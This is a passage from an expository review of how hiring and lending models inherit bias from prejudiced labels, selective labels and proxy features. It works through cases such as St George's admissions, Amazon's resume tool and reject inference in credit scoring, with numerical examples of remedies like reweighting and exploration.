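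The make-up of the student body also hid the problem. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. One reason, according to *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), was clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places after exam results come out. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasian entrants had come through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Evidently, many applicants whom the program had marked down got the grades and were admitted this way. Employers rarely hold a second round like this, so they seldom find out how good the people they rejected were.

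The case also gives some support to the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect. The commission could read the penalties in the program, whereas a panel's motives would have been much harder to establish. Even so, detecting the discrimination took four years and required the school to give the commission access.

### Amazon's abandoned resume tool

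The best-known modern case, Amazon's recruiting tool, is less clear. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on the accounts of five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models drew on some 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

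By 2015, Amazon had realized that its ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not neutral between the sexes. It edited the models to ignore these terms, but that did not guarantee that they wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. In the terms of Proposition 2, the edits made the inputs reveal slightly less about sex, but thousands of other words remained. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

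Dastin does not state what the labels were in this case, only that the models looked for patterns in resumes submitted over ten years, most of them from men. The case may therefore not prove that prejudiced hiring records produce prejudiced models, though people often cite it as proof. If the labels were hiring decisions by managers who favoured men, the case works the same way as the club example.

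Training on resumes that came mostly from men could produce the same kind of penalty even if no hiring decision was prejudiced. Suppose the models learned to distinguish resumes sent to Amazon from a comparison set, much as pymetrics compares current staff with people outside the company. Suppose also that women wrote 10% of the resumes sent to Amazon and 50% of the comparison set, and that 40% of the women in each group mentioned a women's club. A women's club would then appear on 4% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones, and logistic regression would give it a weight of −1.79, more than twice the penalty that the prejudiced managers caused.

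Isley and colleagues propose another explanation. If Amazon's models lacked some job-relevant information that correlates with sex, the word "women's" could have stood in for it, and the models would have penalized the word even if every label had been right. Dastin reports that the models often recommended unqualified people and that their results were almost random by the end. This fits the explanation fairly well, since models missing important information would be expected to perform poorly, but bad labels could have had the same effect.

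Amazon could have tested which explanation was right by asking reviewers who didn't know the applicants' sex to grade a sample of old resumes, then retraining the models on those grades. If the penalty had disappeared, the old labels would have been the likely cause. Otherwise, Amazon could have added job-relevant information to see whether the penalty shrank. No one has reported that Amazon did either, so the case doesn't show how much of the penalty came from prejudice.

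### Reweighting the records

A firm that knows its labels are prejudiced can still use them if it makes some records count for more than others in training, a remedy known as reweighting. In the club example, the odds that a qualified man got the job were 200 to 50, or 4, and the odds for a qualified woman were 125 to 125, or 1. So the firm counts every woman the managers hired four times. The 50 hired women with the club now count as 200, against 50 rejected, which makes 80%. Among people without the club, the hired count as 200 + 4 × 75 = 500, against 125 rejected, which is also 80%. Because the two rates are equal, the club's weight falls to zero.

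*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) shows when this works in general. It assumes that true labels exist and satisfy some fairness rule, for example that men and women are equally likely to deserve a "yes". It also assumes that the person who assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate, and departed from the true labels only as far as a certain amount of bias required. Under the rule in the example, the bias must then have multiplied the odds of a "yes" by the same factor for everyone in a group. Training on the biased labels with weights that reverse this factor is equivalent to training on the true ones, except that some kinds of applicant count for more overall.

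In practice nobody knows the factor, so Jiang and Nachum find it by trial. They train a model, compare its rate of positive predictions for each group, adjust the weights in favour of the group with the lower rate, and train again. This changes no labels, but it requires data on which group each past applicant belonged to, even if the finished model never receives that information.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a simpler kind of prejudice, in which labelers turn a fixed share of one group's true positives into negatives at random. Its formula for the weight uses each group's overall hiring rate. In the club example, the managers hired 200 of 500 men and 125 of 500 women, which gives odds of 0.67 and 0.33 and a weight of 2. That is too small to remove the penalty among qualified applicants, because the overall rates include unqualified applicants, whose labels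 the prejudice didn't change. The model's weight on the club shrinks from −0.79 to −0.34.

Whether reweighting is enough depends on how the firm uses the scores. Blum and Stangl prove only that it restores the right yes-or-no decision at a cut-off of 50%. It does so here, because qualified women with the club score 67% and all other qualified applicants score 74%. But a firm that ranks applicants and interviews from the top would still reach these women after all the other qualified applicants.

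Both methods depend on an assumption about how many people in each group deserved a "yes", which the records don't show. Imagine a firm that has hired 200 of 500 male applicants and 160 of 500 female applicants. Perhaps 250 of each were qualified, and the managers hired 80% of the qualified men but only 64% of the qualified women. Or perhaps 250 men and 200 women were qualified, and the managers hired 80% of both. The hiring totals are the same either way, but reweighting to equal rates would correct a prejudice in the first case and create an unearned advantage in the second. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but defend the assumption where independent evidence supports it, such as for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

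Reweighting can also fail when the hiring rates already look equal. Blum and Stangl give an example that can be illustrated with 800 women, 200 of them qualified. Two thirds of the unqualified women never enter the records, which leaves 200 unqualified women. The managers then reject half of the qualified women by mistake. The records contain 400 women and 100 hires, a rate of 25%, which matches both the true share of qualified women and the men's hiring rate. A method that only corrects differences in hiring rates would change nothing, even though half of the qualified women have the wrong label.

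For such cases, Blum and Stangl recommend a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of each group's recorded positives. With the 60% cut-off, the club model accepts all 200 of the men whom the managers hired but only 75 of the 125 women, so the constraint rules it out. The reasoning assumes that prejudiced managers may have rejected many good women, but that the women they did hire are a random sample of the good ones. Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint leads to the best possible model under a wide range of conditions, such as when the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the true population and the best model is wrong less than a third of the time. The proof assumes that equal shares of both groups are truly qualified, and it fails if the managers hired only women of a certain type.

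### A test with fictitious applicants

To check a remedy properly, a researcher needs records in which the amount of prejudice is known. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a field experiment on age discrimination by the economists Neumark, Burn and Button. They sent 40,208 fictitious resumes to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and had comparable skills, so the researchers could attribute a difference in callbacks between age groups to age.

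Employers called back 2,505 of the 13,401 young applicants, or 19%, and 3,587 of the 25,532 middle-aged and older ones, or 14%. Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to predict these callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its past decisions. The inputs included typing speed, Spanish, college, volunteering and the applicant's age group. Because age group was an input, the experiment tests remedies for bad labels rather than the effect of hiding age.

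The researchers first tried resampling, a common way to even out training data. They randomly deleted records of older applicants who got no callback until both groups had the same callback rate. On the full data, this would remove about 6,300 of the 21,945 such records. On average, it has the same effect as counting each older applicant's callback 1.4 times, so it is similar to reweighting.

The second remedy was to repair the labels. A random forest estimated each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a young person and once as an older one, with everything else the same. The difference is the estimated effect of age on that applicant's chance. The researchers then changed labels in pairs, switching one young applicant from "callback" to "no callback" and one older applicant from "no callback" to "callback", until the two groups had equal callback rates. By the counts above, changing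 about 408 pairs, or roughly 2% of all the labels, would be enough for the full data.

To compare the models, the researchers had each one select the top 16% of applicants. For each age group, they then calculated the false positive rate, which is the share of people labelled "no callback" whom the model selected. They subtracted the older group's rate from the young group's, so a positive gap means the model favours the young.

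| Training labels | Labels used for the test | Gap, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 points |
| Resampled | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

The resampled model appears to favour older people slightly when judged by the original labels, as if resampling had overcorrected, but it still favours the young when judged by the repaired labels. For the neural network, the gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points. When the researchers removed callbacks from the data until the employers' discrimination had roughly doubled, the two gaps for the resampled random forest moved further apart, to −3.8 points on the unrepaired labels and +13.3 on the repaired ones.

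An invented example in the paper shows how a test can mislead this much. A model selects 30 of 100 young applicants labelled "no callback" and 20 of 100 older ones, so the groups' error rates differ by 10 points. If 20 of the young people's callbacks were undeserved, and the model had selected 15 of those 20, the young group's error rate becomes 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the older people deserved a callback they didn't get, and the model had selected 15 of them, the older group's rate becomes 5 out of 80, or 6.25%. The gap is now more than 31 points, although the model's decisions haven't changed.

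The result is a good reason to distrust a fairness test that uses the same prejudiced labels as the training, but it is weaker evidence about which remedy to choose. The researchers did not test the model trained on the original labels against the repaired labels, so the figures don't show how much resampling improved the model. The repaired model also had an advantage, because the same method produced both its training labels and its test labels. Sariola and colleagues themselves point out that nobody knows which of the fictitious applicants deserved a callback.

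The repair method is meant to change the labels that age determined. Among older applicants, it should therefore select those who would have gained most from being young, but the published algorithm selects those who would have gained least. This may be a misprint, but anyone who copies the method should check it.

None of the models predicted callbacks well. The AUC was about 58% for the random forest and 59% for the neural network, compared with 50% for guessing, and repairing the labels lowered the AUC by roughly one point. The low scores are unsurprising because the experimenters had deliberately made the resumes similar, but they mean the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to a real applicant pool.

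Groups in real applicant pools also differ in their skills. To imitate this, the researchers selected records so that 90% of the young applicants and 10% of the older ones listed Spanish, which employers liked. The resampled neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and young applicants by 27 points on the repaired labels.

The repair could aim for equal callback rates only because the experimenters had written the resumes and knew that the groups were comparable. A firm with ordinary records doesn't know whether its groups of applicants are comparable. Before training a model on its recruiters' past decisions, it could test how they behave by adding matched fictitious resumes to the ones they read.

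## When outcomes are known only for people who were accepted

A firm that distrusts its recruiters' past decisions can instead train a model on job performance. But it has performance records only for people it hired, just as a lender knows only whether its borrowers repaid and a landlord knows only whether its tenants paid rent. Computer scientists call these outcomes selective labels because earlier decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded.

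### What 50 hires show about 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people without a degree apply to a firm over several years. The firm normally requires a degree, but it hires 50 of them because a manager who knows their work vouches for them, and 40 of the 50 succeed. The records show an 80% success rate. If 80% of the 950 rejected applicants would also have succeeded, the true rate for applicants without a degree is 80%. If only 20% would have, it is 23%. The records are the same in both cases, and they are compatible with any true rate from 4% (if none of the 950 would have succeeded) to 99% (if all of them would have).

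Suppose the firm also hired 500 graduates, of whom 375 succeeded. A logistic regression whose only input is whether the applicant has a degree would give the lack of one a weight of

ln(40/10) − ln(375/125) = 1.39 − 1.10 = +0.29

The model therefore slightly favours applicants without a degree. The advantage came from the manager's knowledge, but the model doesn't have that information, so it assigns the weight to the missing degree. If the manager had vouched for friends instead of good workers, and only 15 of the 50 had succeeded, the weight would have been −1.95. The 950 people the firm turned down affect neither weight, although the model will mostly score people like them.

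Some developers fill in the missing outcomes by counting everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes this approach as common. If the firm counted everyone it turned down as a failure, the success rate for applicants without a degree would fall from 80% to 4%. The label would then mostly record the firm's own decisions, including any prejudiced ones.

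### When the firm has accepted nobody of a type

Now suppose the firm never hired anyone without a degree. The "no degree" column is then zero in every training record, so training never changes its weight from the starting value, which is usually zero. The model therefore gives an applicant without a degree the same score as an otherwise identical graduate. That score may be too high or too low, and the firm can't find out from its own records.

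With a numerical feature, the guess depends on the type of model. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines the 390,644 applications that the American online lender LendingClub accepted or rejected in 2012. In 180,903 of them (46%), the applicant had a credit score below 660, and none of these people got a loan. A logistic regression trained on the loans would extend the trend it found above 660 to lower scores. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that models built from decision trees can't do this. A tree would give an applicant with a score of 500 the same estimate as an otherwise similar one with 660. The two types of model could therefore disagree about nearly half of the applicants even if they agreed about almost every past borrower.

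### Too few records from one group

Under-representation is a different problem. The labels are correct and the people in the data are typical of their group, but there are too few of them to influence the model much. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a firm with few older employees.

Suppose such a firm has accurate performance records for 900 younger employees and 100 older ones. Half of the younger employees hold a professional certificate, and 80% of those who hold it succeed, compared with 40% of those who don't. Most of the older employees started work before the certificate existed, so only 10 hold it, and 70% of older employees succeed with or without it. A model that uses only the certificate will give anyone who lacks it a score of 45%, which is far too low for the older employees. If the firm had records of 900 older employees, the score would rise to 59%. More records of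 the same kind help here, whereas records of another 50 people with a manager's backing would only show the same 80% success rate.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured how much this matters in seven public datasets, using eight combinations of dataset and trait. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but not the test data. In a separate experiment, they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They then compared the two groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a positive true label whom the model classifies as positive. The table gives the difference in percentage points for four of the eight combinations.

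| Outcome and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Good credit risk, aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |

Removing the group from the training data widened the gap statistically significantly in only two of the eight combinations, while changing all of its positive labels did so in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasizes under-representation, and that a group may even be better off outside the training data if its labels are slightly biased. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. With 20% of the labels changed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six combinations, but only one of these reductions was larger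 than its standard deviation.

The experiment also removed people at random, so those who remained were typical of their group. It therefore doesn't test selective labels, where someone may have hand-picked the few people whose outcomes are known.

### Estimating how rejected borrowers would have repaid

For decades, lenders have tried to correct for selective labels by estimating how the applicants they refused would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Whether this is necessary depends on how they made the old decisions. If a lender used only features that the new model also receives, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features should be equally risky. In that case, according to Kozodoi and colleagues, a logistic regression needs no correction in theory. But if a loan officer rejected some applicants because of court judgments that aren't in the data, or accepted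 some because a manager vouched for them, the two groups differ in a way the model can't detect.

Kozodoi and colleagues compared the main methods using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The last column shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | Main assumption | AUC | Bad loans |
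|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Leaves them out | Accepted borrowers are a good enough guide | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| All bad | Labels every one "bad" | None of them would have repaid | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | Labels each one by its score from a model of accepted borrowers | The same patterns hold among rejected applicants | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Groups them by score and labels a share of each group "bad" | The analyst knows how much riskier they are | 80.4% | 24.0% |
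| Reweighting | Leaves them out, but counts accepted borrowers like them more heavily | Recorded features explain the old decisions | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Heckman model | Models acceptance and repayment together | Unrecorded influences follow a specified statistical pattern | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only those it can score confidently and who aren't too unlike accepted borrowers | The model is right about these people | 81.7% | 22.1% |

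This test is unusually good because Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved normally. If the random sample was typical, and Monedo normally accepted 20–40% of applicants, then about 73–84% of the people it rejected would have failed to repay. Labelling all of them "bad" would therefore have been right most of the time, but it still produced the worst model in the table.

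The researchers' own method performed best, but it lowered the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points. They found a bigger problem in how lenders test their models. Testing only on accepted borrowers gave estimates of the AUC that were off by about 12 points. The error fell to about one point when they added the rejected applicants to the test, drew random labels for them according to their old risk scores, and averaged the results over many draws. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money in a default, they estimated that better training would raise profit by $2.97 per loan and better testing by $29.27.

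Few lenders have a random sample to check against. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would have been 1.7% if every rejected applicant had repaid, and 61% if none had. An earlier study applied a sophisticated correction to the same records, but the reanalysis concludes that they don't contain enough information to determine what the method was correcting.

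A model's guesses about rejected applicants are easily mistaken for evidence. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model that scores small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements. Its developers trained it on approved applicants and then used it to score 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of these as high risk and none as low risk, which the paper takes as a sign that the rejections rested on genuine credit risk. But none of the 264 got the loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid it.

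### Thin credit files

Rejection also leaves a gap in the applicant's own history, because someone who never gets a loan has no repayments for the next lender to see. A credit record with few accounts or a short history is called a thin file.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the effect of thin files using the credit bureau TransUnion's records on 50 million American consumers. They estimated how risky rejected mortgage applicants were by checking whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. More than 90% of the applicants had some other loan on file, so this method avoids much of the guesswork in reject inference, though it assumes that people who default on other debts would also default on a mortgage.

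VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less well for some groups. Its AUC was 7% lower for ethnic and racial minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

A less accurate score can penalize good borrowers even if it isn't biased against them. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, simplified here to a single source of information, the lender combines an applicant's score with the average for the applicant's group:

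estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average

All three quantities are log odds of default, and w is closer to 1 if the score is more precise. Suppose the average risk in both groups is 10% and two applicants have scores that indicate a risk of 2%. With w at 0.8, the lender's estimate is 2.8%. Blattner and Nelson found that the standard deviation of the noise in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. That would lower w to 0.45 and raise the estimate to 4.9%. A lender that accepts risks of up to 4% would approve one applicant and reject the other, although both have the same score. (A noisy score also makes a bad borrower look closer to average, but this is little help if the average applicant doesn't qualify.)

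Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants. They tried using a separate model for each group and giving the smaller group more weight. Neither change did much to close the gap, because the same variables predicted default in much the same way in every group. This fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues, and suggests that the certificate example, where the groups differ sharply, may not be typical of lending.

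Differences in people's types of loan, their past defaults and how much credit history their files held explained more, accounting for about half of the gap in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Most of the rest of the gap came from people who had never defaulted, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a minority or had a low income. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, didn't help.

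Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by up to half. The estimate comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about lenders. They also warn of "credit score hysteresis", in which unequal access to credit today leads to unequal credit files later, and so to more unequal access.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

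An employer can fill gaps in its data by choosing some applicants partly for what it would learn from them. Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters there rejected about 95% of applicants based on the application alone, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

The researchers trained two models on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, using whether the company hired them as the label. Both models then chose whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. The ordinary supervised model picked those with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

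score = estimated chance + 1.96 × B

B is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. The real models had many features, including race and sex. If the only feature were a degree, as in the earlier example with 50 hires without one and 500 with one, applicants without a degree would get a bonus of 0.26 and graduates 0.03. If only five hires had no degree, the bonus for applicants without one would be 0.87, and if 500 had none, it would be 0.06. The model therefore stops favouring applicants with rare features once it has enough data about people like them.

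| Interviewees | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. Compared with the recruiters, the supervised model cut these applicants' share of interviews by more than half, and the exploring model more than doubled it.

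The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because both selected many people whom recruiters had not interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred these people's chances from interviewed applicants with similar records, giving more weight to those whose records had made an interview unlikely. The method fails if recruiters knew something important that the data lack. This seems unlikely because recruiters never met the applicants and had largely the same standardized information as the models.

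The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to test whether recruiters had useful extra information. If they did, the applicants picked by the strictest recruiters should have done better at interview, but they didn't. Li and colleagues then looked at applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance.

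A simpler comparison used only people who had been interviewed. Li and colleagues ranked them by the exploring model and by a model of the recruiters' preferences. Among people whom only one model ranked in the top half, the company had hired 17% of those ranked there by the exploring model and 6% of those ranked there by the model of the recruiters.

Together, these results are good evidence that either model would have chosen better than the recruiters. Exploration may still have lowered the hiring rate, since the exploring model's estimated rate was five points below the supervised model's, although the two were almost equal by the end of the period. When the supervised model had to match the racial mix of the applicant pool, its estimated hiring rate was much lower, at about 10%. Li and colleagues think this is because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, however strong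 or weak the candidates in it were.

The models also learned to predict the company's own hiring decisions, so any prejudice among interviewers would have affected both models. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired, too few to show whether the models would have found better employees. No company has yet used the exploring model in this study to choose real interviewees.

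### Retraining on the model's own choices

Once a model is in use, its decisions determine which outcomes are available to train the next version. This corrects some mistakes but preserves others. Suppose a firm accepts anyone whose estimated chance of success is above 50%. Of its 50 past hires without a degree, 40 succeeded, but only 30% of other applicants without a degree would. The model therefore overestimates their chances and accepts the next 200, of whom 60 succeed. The recorded success rate for hires without a degree falls to 100 out of 250, or 40%, so the next version rejects applicants without a degree.

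Now suppose that only 15 of the 50 succeeded, because the manager had vouched for friends, but that 70% of other applicants without a degree would do well. The model estimates a 30% success rate for everyone without a degree and rejects them all. The firm gets no new outcomes for them, so the estimate is still 30% after ten rounds of retraining.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model 500 times on the loans it had approved. The model improved as the data grew, but the share of bad loans among the applicants it accepted averaged six percentage points higher than for a model trained on everyone's outcomes. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) found that accuracy falls slightly as lenders retrain models in this way. Reject inference may not stop the cycle. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable*,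 later work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that it can raise accuracy while recall, the share of positive cases the model finds, falls sharply.

A low score can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a 14-day cut-off that affects how many credit inquiries count against a consumer. One additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This did not make people with clean records more likely to default, but among those with past credit problems, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. A model trained on these defaults will learn to rate such people as risky. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company trying to forecast default accurately would want to prevent this effect, but one trying only to separate defaulters from other borrowers would not, because the extra defaults make its score look better.

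### What accepting some people at random would reveal and cost

The firm that wrongly estimates 30% could find its mistake by hiring 50 randomly chosen applicants without a degree. If 70% of these applicants would do well, about 35 of the 50 would succeed, and the firm could be reasonably confident that the true rate was between 57% and 83%. Since 75% of its graduates succeed, it should expect only two or three more failures than if it had hired 50 graduates. If the 30% estimate was right, it should expect 22 or 23 more.

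Random approvals can be expensive in lending. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. Under the loan size, interest rate and losses that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, the extra bad loans would cost the lender about $117,000, or $59 per random approval. They also harm borrowers, who end up with a default on their record.

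A lender may not need to approve so many. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this kind of exploration on three real datasets and found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to measure how serious the feedback problem was, at almost no cost. They also found that exploring improved the quality of the lender's rejections, but that a lender who judged the models by accuracy would not have explored at all.

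Another way to limit the losses is to experiment only with borderline applicants. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) tests several versions of this on synthetic data, including approving a random share of the borderline group, favouring those more likely to repay, and considering only people whose confidence interval includes the cut-off for approval. These rules avoid approving the riskiest applicants, but they can also leave a model's confident mistakes uncorrected. With 15 successes among 50 hires, the confidence interval for applicants without a degree runs from about 17% to 43%. This is below the 50% cut-off, so the last rule would never select them. The interval accounts for the small number of hires, but not for the fact that the manager picked his friends.

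## Removing the protected trait from the inputs

Deleting the column for race or sex before training takes almost no work, unlike repairing labels or collecting new outcomes. American lenders do it because the law forbids them to base credit decisions on either trait. A model that does not receive the protected trait as an input is called blind, and one that does is called aware.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) expresses blindness as c(x, 0) = c(x, 1), where c is the decision, x is the applicant's permitted features, and the second number is the applicant's group. The decision has to be the same for both groups. This rules out direct penalties like the ones for race and sex at St George's. Blindness is also easy to check, since anyone with the list of inputs can see whether the trait is on it.

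But the equation compares only people whose other features are identical. If men and women differ in those features, a model that isn't given gender can still accept them at very different rates. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested this on the Adult dataset, American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing the gender column barely changed the models' accuracy or the ratio between women's and men's rates of positive predictions. *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (Cofone, 2019) concludes that blocking information about a protected trait will rarely protect the group, because other information acts as a proxy.

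### Predicting the trait from the other features

After removing a protected trait, a company can measure how much the remaining features reveal about it. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposes training a second model to predict the trait from those features. If this model does no better than guessing, the screening model can't use the features to treat the groups very differently.

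The test uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, because ordinary accuracy would mislead here. If 90% of applicants are white, a model that always predicts "white" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Suppose 20% of group A and 60% of group B rent their homes, and renting is the only feature. The best guess is that renters belong to B and everyone else to A. This is wrong for 20% of A and 40% of B, so the balanced error rate is 30%.

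To decide whether 30% is worryingly low, Feldman and colleagues link the error rate to the four-fifths rule. Take any screening rule that accepts a share β of the minority and a share m of the majority. Now guess that everyone it accepts belongs to the majority and everyone it rejects to the minority. The guesses are wrong for β of the minority and 1 − m of the majority, so

balanced error rate = (1 + β − m) / 2

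At the four-fifths limit, β is 80% of m, so m = 1.25β and the threshold is 1/2 − β/8. If no model can predict the trait with an error rate this low, no decision rule that accepts a share β of the minority can break the four-fifths rule. A lender that turned down all renters would accept 80% of A and 40% of B. Here β is 0.4, so the threshold is 45%, and the 30% error rate is far below it.

The researchers tried the test on data about 1,000 German borrowers, the Adult dataset and the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters. Even without the protected traits, each original dataset produced a selection ratio below 0.8. The researchers then rewrote the features to hide the trait to varying degrees. Almost none of the versions that passed the test produced a ratio below 0.8, and the few that did were very close to it.

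Checking features one at a time can miss combinations that reveal a protected trait. Suppose half the men and half the women in a dataset work part-time, and half of each have children, so neither fact alone reveals anyone's sex. If 80% of the women either have children and work part-time or have no children and work full-time, but only 20% of the men do, the two facts together identify sex correctly 80% of the time. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes such combinations as "de-anonymizing" the groups. A simple linear model would miss this combination, but a decision tree would find it, so the model in the test should be at least as flexible as the screening model.

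Failing the test shows only that some rule based on these features would have a disparate impact, and the company's own model may ignore the features that reveal the trait. Passing is also hard to establish where few people are accepted. If an employer accepts 2% of men and 1% of women, women have half the men's chance, but guessing people's sex from the decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.5%. The test's threshold in this case is 49.9%, and few datasets are large enough to distinguish that from 50%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that, in the extreme case, a rule can have a disparate impact even with a balanced error rate of exactly 50%.

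### How a harmless feature gets a penalty

A model trained without the protected trait may give weight to a proxy such as renting, even when the training labels are correct and renting has no effect on default. If the trait were among the inputs, the weight on renting would be zero.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 5% of A and 9% of B default. Within each group, renters and non-renters default equally often.

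| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 10 of 200 default (5%) | 54 of 600 default (9%) | 64 of 800 default (8.0%) |
| Others | 40 of 800 default (5%) | 36 of 400 default (9%) | 76 of 1,200 default (6.3%) |

The blind model can learn only from the last column, so it estimates a default risk of 8.0% for renters and 6.3% for everyone else. Renters default more often in that column because 75% of them belong to group B, compared with 33% of the others. The model's average estimate is 6.7% for group A, whose true rate is 5%, and 7.3% for group B, whose true rate is 9%.

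Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, applies the standard formula for it to discrimination. Suppose an outcome y depends on a permitted feature x, a protected trait s and random noise e:

y = b₀ + b₁x + γs + e

If an analyst leaves out s and fits a straight line to x alone, the weight on x comes out as b₁ + Δ, where

Δ = γ × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

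Cov(x, s) is the covariance of the feature and the trait, which measures how far they vary together, and Var(x) is the variance of the feature. In the example, b₁ is zero, γ is 4 percentage points, the covariance is 0.10 and the variance is 0.24. Δ is therefore 1.7 points, which is the gap between 8.0% and 6.3%. (With a yes-or-no feature, the fraction is just the difference in group make-up, here 75% minus 33%.)

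Collecting more records doesn't reduce Δ, which is zero only if the trait makes no difference to the outcome once the feature is known, or if the feature is unrelated to the trait. Adding features that explain why B defaults more often would shrink Δ by lowering γ.

Which group the blind model treats worse depends on the measure. The model understates B's risk, so B's borrowers would on average pay less interest than their defaults warrant. By this standard it treats renters in group A worst, because it overstates their risk by three points. But if the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 7%, it rejects all renters. Of the people who would have repaid, it then accepts 80% of those in A and only 40% of those in B. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) found the same pattern in a lending model that used only financial features. The model was more likely to approve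 better-educated applicants, both among those who would repay and among those who would not.

A model given the protected trait would correct the estimates but not this inequality. With the same 7% cut-off, it would accept everyone in A and nobody in B, including the 910 people in B who would have repaid.

Removing the protected trait can also hurt everyone. *Protecting the Protected Group* gives an example in which the same feature is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. Suppose 90% of self-employed people and 50% of employees in group A repay, while in group B the figures are reversed. If the groups are the same size and half of each are self-employed, a model without group as an input would predict a 70% repayment rate for both the self-employed and employees. A lender that requires 80% would then lend to nobody, although with group as an input it could lend to half of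 each group.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues looked for errors of this kind at a large American online lending platform. The platform automatically approves and prices unsecured personal loans, using a model that receives neither race nor gender. The platform gave the researchers the records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and all the variables its model used, but not the model's risk scores.

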